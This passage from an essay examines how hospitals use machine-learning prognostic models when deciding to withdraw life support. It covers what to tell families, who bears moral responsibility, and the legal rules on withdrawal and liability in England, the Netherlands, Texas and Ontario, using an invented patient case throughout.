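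Perceived competence seems to explain part of the gap in approval. When the story described both doctors as precise and admired by colleagues, people approved of withdrawal about equally, but they approved less of the robot for continuing life support. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a robot's competence may prefer the safer choice of keeping the patient alive. That could explain the gap over withdrawal, but not why people approved less of a competent robot when it continued life support.

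Explainability had a smaller effect. In the last experiment, 1,097 people read about an AI that withdrew life support and either could or couldn't explain its method. Being able to explain it raised approval by 0.21 points (interval 0.05 to 0.36), about as much as a 12-percentage-point increase in accuracy. The experiment didn't include a human doctor, so it can't show how much of the gap in approval between the AI and a doctor comes from a lack of explanation.

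Laakasuo and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. The participants were judging a stranger in a futuristic story, and most of the differences were less than one point on a seven-point scale. A son who hears about a prognostic model while his mother is in a coma could react quite differently.

Public approval doesn't settle what is right. The story about Andy doesn't say what he wanted, yet in the first experiment people approved more of withdrawing his life support than of continuing it. If he had wanted to stay on it, their approval wouldn't have justified withdrawing it. Lower approval of an AI may reflect a sound concern, such as that a machine can't answer for its decision, or a false belief about how accurate it is. We can't tell which from the ratings. But they do suggest that many people regard an AI's role as morally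 relevant, which matters when a hospital decides what to tell families.

### What to tell the family

The family needs to know that the team used a model, what it predicts, how uncertain the prediction is, and who is making the decision. The phrase "poor outcome expected" leaves all of this out, and many people would take it to mean that the patient will die.

The doctor might say something like this to the invented woman's son:

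> "Your mother hasn't woken up, and we're worried that her brain is badly injured. We examined her, did our own tests and used a computer model based on what happened to earlier patients. The model predicts that she will die, stay unconscious or be left severely disabled. When its developers tested it, 2 of the 182 people who got this prediction recovered. Her chance could be higher, perhaps one in ten, because some of the others died after doctors stopped their treatment, and nobody knows whether they would have recovered. The model doesn't take into account what matters to her, and it isn't making the decision. We are responsible for what we recommend. We'd like you to help us understand what she would say if she could hear this. We're continuing treatment while we repeat the tests, and you don't have to answer today."

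The "one in ten" comes from the invented correction for hidden recoveries, so a real hospital would need its own figure and should say so if it doesn't have one. The doctor should also say whether the team's findings agree with the model's prediction, and mention any favourable sign the model doesn't use.

The number is useful only once the son can connect it with her values, which determine how small a chance she would think worth pursuing. The doctor could ask him whether she would accept several more weeks on a ventilator for a one in ten chance of recovery, and then whether one in a hundred would change her answer. The doctor could also ask which disabilities she could live with. If he says "I couldn't bear to lose her", the doctor can acknowledge that and then return to what she would say.

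It is probably better to ask the family about the patient's life and values before giving them the prediction. A son who has just heard "2 in 182" may remember mainly those of her remarks that fit a decision to stop life support. This order is a precaution based on how people anchor on numbers, and is worth testing with real families.

If the hospital also used a preference predictor, the doctor should present its result separately from the prognosis. The prediction that the patient is unlikely to recover and the prediction that she would refuse treatment rest on different evidence, and a tired relative could easily mistake them for a single recommendation to stop treatment. Families should be able to decline to see the predicted preference, unless the patient had asked for the predictor to be used.

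### Whether the family is owed this information

One argument for telling the son about the model's prediction is that, as her surrogate, he speaks for his mother, who would have been entitled to know the reasons for a proposal to end her life support. Furlan and colleagues write that opaque systems undermine respect for patients, who may not clearly understand the rationale for a proposal they receive. Leaving out the model would make the rationale even less clear. Knowing about the prediction also lets the son ask useful questions, such as whether the developers tested the model on people like his mother. He may also know something the hospital has missed, such as a sedative she was taking at home.

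The main objection to telling the family about the algorithm is that doctors don't list every tool they use. They don't mention that a pupillometer contains an algorithm, for example, and a long account of software could distract the family from the news that a parent may die. But a pupillometer only measures one sign, whereas a prediction of the outcome could by itself change what the team proposes.

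Telling the family about the model could also do harm. Some relatives may trust a computer's number more than they should. Others may reject a sound prediction because it came from a machine, and the patient might then get weeks of treatment she would have refused. Many clinicians fear that families will distrust such tools. These risks are good reasons to explain the model carefully, but they don't justify hiding it. A family that learns about it later, from the records or in a formal dispute, will have more reason for distrust.

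A hospital could tell the family whenever a doctor advising on withdrawal has seen the model's prediction. This is more practical than telling them only when the prediction influenced the proposal, because the experiments on clinicians' estimates suggest that doctors often can't tell when they have been influenced. In a silent trial, doctors don't see the predictions, so this reason for telling the family doesn't apply, although research rules may still require the hospital to inform them.

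## Working out who is morally responsible

In the invented conversation, the doctor tells the woman's son, "We are responsible for what we recommend." But the doctor's team didn't choose the records used to build the model, set its cut-off or decide to put the flag in the woman's file. If the withdrawal turns out to be a mistake, the son may reasonably ask which of the people involved should answer for it.

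A person is morally responsible for a decision if others can properly ask them for their reasons and blame or excuse them for it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that someone can be morally responsible without being legally liable, and vice versa. Someone can also owe an explanation without being to blame, as when a doctor who did nothing wrong has to explain to a son why his mother died.

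### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have controlled the act and understood well enough what they were doing and what would probably follow. Anyone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless the failure was their own fault. A doctor who didn't know that sedatives were still affecting a patient has an excuse if the laboratory reported the wrong level, but not if the doctor never thought to check.

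Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 features of the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour window. The record doesn't include the fluid a patient loses through skin and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid even when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. The doctor can refuse the dose, and so meets both conditions for the final choice. But the doctor can't correct the calculation behind the recommendation and may not know how it works.

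The invented woman's doctors are in a similar position. They control whether and when to withdraw life support, but they can't see how the developers counted earlier deaths. Applying the two conditions to everyone involved gives roughly this division:

| Party | What the party controls | What the party can know | What the party should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible doctor | Whether and when to propose withdrawal | The patient's signs, the waiting period, the reported error rate | The decision about this patient, including the weight given to the flag |
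| Hospital | Whether to use the model, how to display it, workload, rules on disagreement | The results of its own silent trial and audits | Introducing the model and the conditions in which doctors use it |
| Developer | The training records, the cut-off, the warnings | How many recorded poor outcomes followed withdrawal | The evidence for the model and its known faults |
| Regulator | The terms on which the developer may sell the model | What developers submit and hospitals report | The standard of evidence it accepted |
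| Surrogate | Agreeing or objecting, where the law allows | The patient's values | An honest account of her wishes |
| Model | Nothing by choice | Nothing in the sense the condition requires | Nothing |

The son isn't responsible for a false prognosis he had no way of questioning, but he would be responsible if he hid his mother's advance directive because he wanted her house. A nurse who stops the ventilator controls that act and should be free to object to it, but has no more insight into the model than the doctor has.

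Developers are easy to overlook because they never meet the patient. Habli and colleagues want assessments of moral accountability to include them, along with the engineers who vouch for a system's safety. These engineers often rely on a safety case, a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the invented model should have disclosed that 150 of the 300 poor outcomes were deaths after withdrawal. Habli and colleagues also think that developers can't settle the question of safety before launch, because doctors change their behaviour when they start using a system. Developers therefore still have duties after they sell it.

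### Why the model itself isn't responsible

The flag may have contributed to the woman's death, but contributing to a death isn't enough for moral responsibility. The model calculates a score from her findings, but it can't decide that the score is too uncertain to report, and it doesn't understand that "poor outcome" refers to somebody's life. Batôt and Belli (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Algorithmic care* by applying the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, arguing that predictive models can shape a moral judgement but can't make one.

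*Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) includes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards among the things a machine would need in order to answer for its conduct. A more fluent system, such as a language model, could already write the son a moving apology, but the apology wouldn't be good evidence that the system regretted anything or would act differently next time.

Some philosophers think machines may be able to bear responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like companies and other group agents, which can bear a form of responsibility. He also notes that Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. The comparison with companies is good up to a point. People sensibly blame companies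 even though companies feel no remorse, so a machine's lack of feelings isn't enough to show that it can't be responsible.

But a company contains people who can understand a complaint, give the real reasons for a decision and change a policy because the complaint was right. A defender of machine responsibility would have to show that a system could do these things itself, and that blaming it adds something to blaming those who built and run it. Otherwise, blaming the system would give its makers a convenient way to avoid blame.

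### Whether there is a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility because a machine shaped the decision. The classic argument is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. The operator takes responsibility for using the machine as described, and the manufacturer takes responsibility if the machine behaves differently. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for learning machines because their behaviour depends on experience as well as on the original program, so neither party can fully predict it. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machine actions they couldn't sufficiently control.

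One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks it's unjust to blame the programmer when a healthy patient gets a false diagnosis, because the programmer did the best anyone could. An expert can't check each result either, because the system is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist.

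That last point limits how far his argument applies to intensive care. The invented woman has doctors at her bedside, and they can usually wait. The model that flagged her record also doesn't keep learning on the ward. Matthias may be right that nobody could have predicted that particular flag, but a person would still have to withdraw life support.

He also dismisses statistics as an answer, because a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make a mistake. This seems too strict for medicine. The hypothetical developers can't foresee which patient their model will wrongly flag, but they know from its 1% false positive rate that it will wrongly flag somebody. A hospital that withdrew life support from every flagged patient would have accepted those deaths in advance and could fairly be asked to justify that.

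As an example of a known error rate, Batôt and Belli cite a University of Pennsylvania model, built to predict death within 180 days among cancer outpatients, that identified only 27% of those who died. They regard the resulting failures to offer timely palliative care as moral failures. That is too harsh if applied to every missed patient, since some may have shown no sign that death was near. The judgement would be fair if a clinic knew the model missed 73% of deaths and stopped looking for dying patients it hadn't flagged.

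Habli and colleagues think that having a human make the decision only partly closes the gap in responsibility. They describe a dilemma in which doctors who take the time to form their own opinion gain little from the system, while doctors who accept its advice blindly lose control and understanding. The system is more useful to the first group than they suggest, because a doctor who has made an independent estimate can investigate why the model's differs. The dilemma does apply to doctors who have no time to make their own estimate, and the hospital should then answer for their workload.

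Tigard denies that there is a gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, either we can trace a harm to people, who are then responsible, or we can't. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then we shouldn't expect to find a culprit and nothing is missing. This is convincing about blame. If everyone took proper care, the son may be angry without anyone deserving his anger. The argument is less convincing about explanation, because he still needs to know what happened even if nobody is to blame.

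Tigard takes up this need in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021). People who have suffered harm express disappointment or anger partly to get a response, such as an apology and a change in behaviour. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with him that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control, and that society manages to hold them responsible anyway. It adds a justification that it finds missing from his account, which is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. For example, a hospital that has to explain one death to a family will probably ask the developer harder questions about the next model.

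In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect this dispute to an older one about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude matter to responsibility. People who think responsibility is mainly about deserving blame will see a gap when a patient dies and no one is to blame. Those who think it is mainly about owing others an answer will look for whoever owes one, which in a hospital is usually several people.

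### Whether the doctor who signs bears everything

The simplest rule would make the doctor who signs the order responsible for the whole decision. It would give the family one person to ask and stop doctors from using the software as an excuse. The doctor also has the last chance to prevent a mistake.

A doctor may have the last chance to stop a mistake but be unable to recognise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects its owners. Danaher describes Elish's concern that users of automated driving may be blamed for technology they had no part in designing. If the developers in the invented case concealed how many deaths followed withdrawal,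 blaming only the doctor would also leave the model unchanged for the next patient.

Sharing responsibility avoids this, but *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) warns that responsibility spread across designers, clinicians and institutions "becomes nobody's specific moral concern". Batôt and Belli share that worry. Singer holds that doctors are responsible for the foreseeable results of what they do and fail to do, and that standard protocols shouldn't dilute that responsibility. Batôt and Belli therefore want institutions to keep a traceable chain from the data to the bedside, so that every predictable outcome has "a clear moral owner".

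Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in rejecting the assumption behind the worry about dilution, that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. If two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death, though not solely responsible. In the same way, the hospital's responsibility for installing a poor model doesn't excuse a doctor who failed to examine the patient.

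Kiener also argues that people must sometimes answer for harm that wasn't their fault. In his account, it's enough that they caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. After the accident, his reason to protect the child becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents, explaining what happened and acknowledging his part in it.

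Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who holds that the driver isn't answerable because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his. Kiener accepts that his argument isn't conclusive and presents it as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do. The argument fits medicine well because it lets a doctor say "I'm sorry, and I will tell you everything I know" without admitting to a fault that didn't exist.

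On this view, AI produces too many answerable people rather than too few. Even a small contribution makes someone answerable, though those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer and should perhaps answer first. People who made no causal contribution can say so. The developer has a good case that the model didn't contribute to the death if the invented doctor had already decided on withdrawal and the flag changed nothing, but not if the doctor saw the flag and then lowered the estimate from 15% to 4%. The first estimate, which the hospital keeps to detect over-reliance, is therefore also evidence of who has to answer.

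Even when many people are answerable for parts of the decision, getting answers could still be miserable for the family. The son might hear about the examination from the doctor, about procurement from a manager and about training data from a company's lawyer, with each referring him to the others. It would be better if the responsible doctor, or another named person, answered him first and got the missing answers for him. Before it starts using the algorithm, the hospital should decide who will answer each kind of question, so that no one has to answer for things they couldn't have known.

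### Moral distress and the charge of evasion

Moral distress is the strain of acting against one's moral judgement, or of having to choose when every option seems wrong. Danaher's argument concerns the second kind. He calls a choice tragic if two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other, and Danaher thinks this feeling reflects something real.

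Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can convince themselves that there was no conflict, hand the decision to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the regret. Handing it over usually moves the burden to someone else, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at disturbing material so that other users don't have to. Machines feel no distress, so delegating to them could spare everyone that burden. But this works only if people stop treating the choice as some human's responsibility, which is why he would welcome some responsibility gaps.

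Relief would benefit doctors, and a son who fears that he decided whether his mother died. Danaher's argument is philosophical, though, and doesn't show that delegating the decision would reduce distress in intensive care. Someone still has to stop the ventilator, and a computer's prediction may not comfort a nurse who thinks the patient might wake.

The invented model also fails Danaher's own conditions. He would delegate only tragic choices, and only to a system that is reliable and deals with the moral trade-offs involved. The model's error rate is in doubt, and the model includes no values. Many withdrawals aren't tragic in his sense either. If the woman had clearly said she would refuse treatment at these odds, her doctors might still grieve, but her wishes would largely resolve the conflict. Choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed is a better example of a tragic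 choice.

An obvious objection to delegation is that it is a way of avoiding responsibility. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's resources are as responsible as if they had allocated them personally. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless in itself. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may do well to ask an arbitrator, and asking doesn't make the arbitrator's decision theirs. He adds that people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices.

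An arbitrator can hear both sides and give reasons, which weakens the comparison with an algorithm. Danaher even suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable for tragic choices, since making the trade-offs explicit isn't always good. Opacity might comfort the person who delegates the decision, but nobody could explain the decision about his mother's life to the son.

Danaher takes seriously the risk of agency laundering, in which people obscure their own responsibility by handing a decision to something else. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm. Those precautions would help, and Danaher is right that people are often too quick to blame those who face hard choices. But doctors can get much of the relief without giving the decision to a machine. A hospital can protect doctors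 who decided carefully from undeserved blame, let two of them share a difficult decision, and send a manager with them to meet the family. The doctors would still have to explain the decision.

### A flawed model that the team couldn't check

The remaining sections change the invented case in four ways. In each version, some people owe an explanation of what happened, some owe an apology, and some owe a repair. Nobody can undo a death, so repair here means steps such as correcting the model or checking whether the same mistake affected other patients.

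Suppose the woman would have wanted treatment to continue if she had at least a 10% chance of recovery. The hospital has assured its doctors that it checked the model and that only 2 of 182 flagged patients recovered. The team waits long enough, rules out sedation, finds nothing that contradicts the flag and withdraws life support. Reviewers later discover the problem with earlier withdrawals and estimate that her chance was 11%.

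Nobody will know whether she would have recovered. But her doctors made a decision that was wrong by her own standard, because the number they relied on was wrong. They couldn't have discovered this, so they don't deserve blame. They still owe her son an explanation and should say they are sorry for their part in what happened. They should also tell him that he answered their questions honestly and that the error wasn't his.

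The hospital has a weaker excuse. It could have asked how many poor outcomes followed the withdrawal of life support, and it told its doctors that the model was sound. It owes an apology that admits this fault. It should also switch off the flag and review other cases in which doctors withdrew life support after a flag.

The developers owe the hospital and the son an account of how they counted those deaths, and they should warn every other hospital that uses the model. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. The developers deserve serious blame if they knew about the problem and kept quiet, and less if they followed a common research practice without thinking about it. Either way, they have the same things to explain and repair. A regulator that approved the model should explain why it accepted the 1% and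 ask for better evidence in future.

### A known warning that the team ignored

Now suppose the developers have warned the hospital that the model often wrongly flags patients whose kidneys clear sedatives slowly. The warning appears beside the flag. The woman's kidneys are failing. Her doctor reads the warning but withdraws life support that afternoon without checking her drug levels.

The doctor had control and knew about the danger, so the kind of excuse Matthias describes doesn't apply. The doctor should tell the son what the warning said, explain why they didn't act on it, and plainly admit fault. "We're sorry for your loss" would be evasive. Colleagues who also saw the warning and said nothing owe an explanation too, although a junior nurse with little power to intervene deserves much less blame than a second consultant.

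The developers have done part of their duty by giving a warning specific enough to act on, which "Interpret with caution" wouldn't have been. In Matthias's terms, a manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. The developers should still ask why the model produces a flag when the record shows failing kidneys. The hospital has to answer for displaying the flag in those cases and for any workload that made the check difficult. It can repair the fault by blocking the flag until someone has ruled out sedation. The doctor should help repair it by cooperating with a review and changing how they practise.

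### A correct prediction that the team rejected

Suppose instead that the doctor rejects the prediction and continues treatment for six weeks. The woman develops infections and pressure sores, regains just enough awareness to show distress, and never recovers further. She had told her son that she would refuse months of intensive care for a very small chance of recovery.

Doctors can't escape responsibility by saying that the team merely carried on treatment. Batôt and Belli's use of Singer supports this, because it holds doctors responsible for foreseeable suffering whether they cause it by acting or by failing to stop. But continuing too long and withdrawing too early aren't necessarily equally bad, because a team can still change course only if it has continued treatment.

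The outcome also does not prove that the doctor was wrong to disagree with the prediction. If the patient had pulled her hand away from a painful stimulus, and the team had agreed on five more days of treatment and a review, rejecting the prediction at first would have been reasonable. The doctor would then owe the patient's son an explanation and an expression of regret for what his mother went through, but no admission of fault for those five days. Continuing treatment for another five weeks without a review would need a separate justification.

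The doctor is more to blame if they dismissed the model because they dislike computers, or continued life support for fear of criticism despite knowing the patient's wishes. That doctor owes an apology for the avoidable suffering. The immediate priority is to relieve the patient's distress and reconsider treatment in light of what she wanted. The hospital should then find out whether its doctors often ignore sound predictions, and whether they do so because it never showed them the evidence.

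If her son had insisted on treatment that he knew she didn't want, he would share some responsibility. But a frightened relative deserves more understanding than a doctor who should have asked what she would have said. The developers don't need to apologize for a correct prediction.

### A policy that penalises disagreement

In the last version, the hospital counts every rejected prediction against a doctor in the annual appraisal. The woman's doctor estimates her chance of recovery at 15%, enough for her to want treatment, but has already disagreed with the model twice this year. The doctor records 4%, recommends withdrawal, and she dies.

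The managers who wrote the policy deserve most of the blame. They discouraged independent judgement and then relied on the doctor's signature as proof of it, which weakens any defence that the doctor made the final decision. This is very close to the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Blaming the algorithm would be agency laundering, because people wrote the policy and it is not opaque.

How much the policy excuses the doctor depends on the penalty for breaking it. The threat of dismissal reduces a person's control much more than the prospect of an awkward meeting. Even under strong pressure, the doctor could probably have asked for a second opinion or recorded the real estimate. The doctor therefore owes the son the truth about the 15% and an apology for recommending something that contradicted it. The managers should apologise in person rather than leave that conversation to the doctor.

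To repair the damage, the hospital should abolish the penalty, protect doctors who report similar pressure, and review every withdrawal that followed a flag while the policy was in force. The developers bear little responsibility unless they encouraged the policy, for instance by promising the hospital that fewer disagreements would mean better care. The doctor may also suffer moral distress of the first kind, from having acted against their own judgement. In that case, the model has added to the distress that Danaher hoped machines could relieve.

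## Meeting the legal duties and recording the decision

The son might accept that nobody deserves blame for his mother's death and still ask whether the team had the legal power to stop her treatment. The answer depends on where the hospital is, because England, the Netherlands, Texas and Ontario give that power to different people. Even a hospital that had the power to withdraw life support may be liable, meaning legally bound to pay compensation or face punishment, if it made the decision carelessly.

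### Who may authorise withdrawal

In England, the son can't consent or refuse for his mother merely because he is her next of kin. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, her doctors decide in her best interests, after considering her wishes, beliefs and values and consulting the people close to her. A valid advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment takes precedence. If she had appointed an attorney with express authority over such treatment, the attorney would normally decide.

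The Supreme Court held in *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018) that doctors don't need a judge's approval to stop treatment when they and the family agree that stopping is in the patient's best interests. The Court of Appeal considered a case where they disagreed in *Lesley Barnor Townsend -v- Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). The UK Supreme Court's official summary of the later appeal, *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)* (2026), gives the facts. Strokes had left Mr Barnor with extensive brain damage, and he depended on dialysis. His doctors saw no prospect of meaningful neurological recovery, but his family believed he was responding to them. When his dialysis line failed in January 2026, the hospital trust decided not to insert another long-term line. It called this a clinical decision and didn't go to court.

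On 17 February, a judge refused Mr Barnor's daughter permission to bring the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that refusal on 23 February, but Mr Barnor died on the morning of 27 February, before the hearing listed for that day.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* quotes the main passages of the judgment. If discussion and mediation can't resolve a disagreement about continuing life-sustaining treatment, the responsible NHS body must apply to the Court of Protection and pay for the application. The hospital can't avoid this by calling withdrawal a clinical decision. The court can't force doctors to give treatment they consider inappropriate, and Lord Justice Baker expected that in many cases, perhaps most, it would agree that treatment should stop. In the invented woman's case, the hospital couldn't rely on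 the flag to end a dispute with her son.

The commentary expresses doubt that the ruling is right. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court held that patients who lack capacity can't use the best-interests test to demand more than other patients could. The court has since given the trust permission to appeal against the ruling and will hear the case on 12 and 13 January 2027. As of December 2026, English hospitals therefore have to follow a rule that may soon change.

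Dutch doctors have more discretion. Thoral and colleagues note that the law in the Netherlands permits withdrawal when the treating doctor considers treatment futile. Under the Dutch Civil Code, a representative consents to treatment for a patient who can't. A court may have appointed this person, or the patient may have authorised them in writing. Otherwise the role falls to the patient's partner, then to close relatives such as an adult child. But the representative can't insist on treatment that a good doctor wouldn't give. In 1989 the Arnhem appeal court held that tube feeding Ineke Stinissen, who had been in a coma since 1974, was medical treatment, which her doctor could stop if it had become pointless. A family that objects can ask a civil judge for an urgent order, but the hospital has no general duty to go to court first.

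Under chapter 166 of the Texas Health and Safety Code, a doctor must certify in writing that the patient's condition is terminal or irreversible before the family's decision counts. If the patient left no directive and has no guardian or appointed agent, the attending physician and a relative can then decide together to withdraw life support. Her spouse has priority, followed by her adult children.

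If her son insisted on treatment that the physician considered inappropriate, a hospital committee would review the case. Since September 2023, hospitals have had to give families at least seven days' notice of the meeting. If the committee agrees with the physician, the hospital must keep her on life support for another 25 days while it helps look for a hospital willing to continue. After that the physician may withdraw it, and the law protects doctors who followed the procedure from civil and criminal liability. In *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center* (2020), a Texas appeals court blocked a withdrawal because an earlier version of the procedure probably denied the patient due process. Prince and colleagues report a similar criticism, that such committees give the decision to more doctors without outside review.

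Ontario gives the family the most power. Its Health Care Consent Act ranks the people who may consent for an incapable patient, and the son would decide if nobody ranked above him. In *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that withdrawing life support counts as treatment under the Act, so doctors need the surrogate's consent. Hassan Rasouli's doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, and his wife refused to let them stop the ventilator. While the case was in the courts, doctors changed the diagnosis to a minimally conscious state.

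Ontario doctors who think a surrogate is wrongly refusing consent to withdrawal can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal that must start its hearing within seven days. The Board decides whether the surrogate followed the patient's earlier wishes or, if none apply, acted in her best interests. It can order the surrogate to comply, and the surrogate can appeal to a court. Prince and colleagues describe all of Canada as prohibiting unilateral withdrawal, but the *Rasouli* judgment concerned Ontario's Act, and the position in other provinces may differ.

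The European Convention on Human Rights sets a minimum standard for England and the Netherlands. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Medmoune c. France* (2026), French doctors had withdrawn life support from a man whose advance directive asked for the opposite. The judges found no violation of the right to life. According to Courthouse News, they relied on the process, which requires doctors to consult widely and justify their choice. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Withdrawing clinically inappropriate life-sustaining treatment* adds that the family had an effective way to challenge the doctors in court. A hospital that withdrew life support because of an algorithm's unexplained prediction would find it much harder to show that it had followed such a process.

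### Where a model's output could enter as evidence

No published court or tribunal decision appears to have considered a machine-learning prediction in a dispute over withdrawing life support. The existing rules still show which question such a prediction would be relevant to.

| Place | What a prediction could help to decide | Who would weigh it |
|---|---|---|
| England | Whether continuing is in the patient's best interests | Her doctors, or a judge if there is a dispute |
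| Netherlands | Whether treatment has become futile | The treating doctor, then a civil judge if the family objects |
| Texas | Whether her condition is terminal or irreversible, and whether treatment is inappropriate | The attending physician and the hospital's committee |
| Ontario | Whether treatment is likely to improve her condition or slow its decline | The surrogate, then the Board |

A doctor or statistician would probably have to present the prediction as part of an expert opinion. The son's lawyer could then ask how many poor outcomes in the developers' test were deaths after withdrawal. A witness who couldn't answer would have trouble defending the 1.1%. Texas judges have to screen scientific testimony for reliability, and in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours v. Robinson* (1995) the state's Supreme Court listed a technique's potential rate of error among the relevant factors. With the invented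 model, the two sides would argue over whether the error rate was 1% or 8.7%.

Even an undisputed prediction would settle only part of what an English judge must decide. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Supporting lay participants in a Serious Medical Treatment case before Henke J* (2026) describes a recent hearing about a patient known as DE. The observer thought the court obtained the best possible evidence of his wishes and values from his friends and family, and called such evidence essential to deciding his best interests. A preference predictor might supplement that evidence, but a judge would want to know which of the patient's own words it relied on.

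Data protection law may limit how a Dutch hospital uses the flag. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, if a hospital's doctors almost always followed the flag, their signatures might not be enough to show that a human made the decision. In published decisions, no court appears to have tested this argument on a medical prognosis.

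### A claim against the doctor

Suppose the woman in the example died after life support was withdrawn, and her son believes the withdrawal was wrongful. To win a negligence claim against her doctor, he would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a loss the law recognises. The doctor clearly owed her a duty of care because she was the doctor's patient.

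The standard is broadly that of a reasonably careful doctor in the same field. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, a test from *Bolam* (1957). Since *Bolitho* (1997), their opinion must also withstand logical analysis, so a doctor couldn't defend trusting the model uncritically just by finding colleagues who did the same.

A doctor who withdrew life support because of the flag alone would be in a weak legal position. The British guideline calls for doctors to wait at least 72 hours, rule out sedation and find two recognised signs, and a machine-learning prediction is not one of those signs. A doctor who followed the guideline, and had good reason to think the patient would have refused further treatment, would have a strong defence even if the flag later proved wrong. Guidelines aren't law, but judges often treat them as evidence of good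 practice, and a doctor who departs from one needs a reason.

Rejecting the model's advice is safer at present because no guideline requires doctors to use the model. The doctor could still be negligent for ignoring the findings behind the prediction, such as a brain scan that showed widespread injury. Continuing treatment also carries legal risks, because English doctors may treat an incapacitated patient only in her best interests and would break the law by ignoring a valid advance refusal, however reasonable their prognosis. If models prove reliable and hospitals adopt them widely, courts may come to expect a careful doctor to consult one.

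The Mental Capacity Act protects English doctors from liability for their actions if they held the reasonable beliefs it requires, according to University Hospital Southampton's *The Mental Capacity Act and clinical decisions*. Here, those beliefs are that the patient lacked capacity and that withdrawing life support was in her best interests. The protection doesn't cover negligence in carrying out the withdrawal. A sound prediction could help to show that the doctor's belief was reasonable, but only if the doctor also considered what the patient would have wanted.

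In Ontario, a doctor who withdrew treatment without the surrogate's consent or a ruling from the Board would be breaking the law, even if the prediction was perfect. In Texas, a doctor who skipped the committee procedure would lose the immunity it offers.

### Claims against the hospital and the developer

An English NHS trust is liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, so in practice the son would sue the trust. Dutch law makes a hospital liable for treatment errors on its premises even if the doctor is self-employed. Many doctors in Texas and Ontario are independent of the hospital where they work, so the hospital may not be liable for their mistakes. The son might then need to show that the hospital itself was at fault.

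He could look for that fault in how the hospital selected the model, trained its staff and monitored the results. The hospital may have bought the model without asking how the developers counted deaths after withdrawal, or told doctors that the flag was 99% accurate without explaining that 99% was its specificity. It may also have noticed that withdrawals among flagged patients rose from 49% to 80% and done nothing. Such failures could make the hospital liable even if the doctor acted reasonably on the information available.

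A claim against the developer is usually about a defective product or an inadequate warning. One false positive doesn't prove a defect, since every prognostic test produces some errors. The son would have a better case if the developer had advertised a 1% false positive rate without disclosing that 150 of the 300 poor outcomes were deaths after withdrawal. A doctor who knew that might have continued treatment.

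Dutch claimants will soon have an easier route under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and doesn't require them to prove fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. If the invented hospital had installed its model in 2025, the old rules would normally govern a claim about that version.

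Under the new directive, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. It owes the family the same amount even if a doctor was also careless, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. A clause such as "the clinician makes the final decision" therefore wouldn't be a complete defence.

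The directive doesn't apply in England, Ontario or Texas. England has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it's unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. An Ontario claimant would normally have to prove negligence. The Texas Supreme Court confirmed in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012) that manufacturers of prescription drugs can usually meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. A developer might argue that the same rule covers prognostic software, but its warning would still have to be adequate.

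### Why causation is hard to prove

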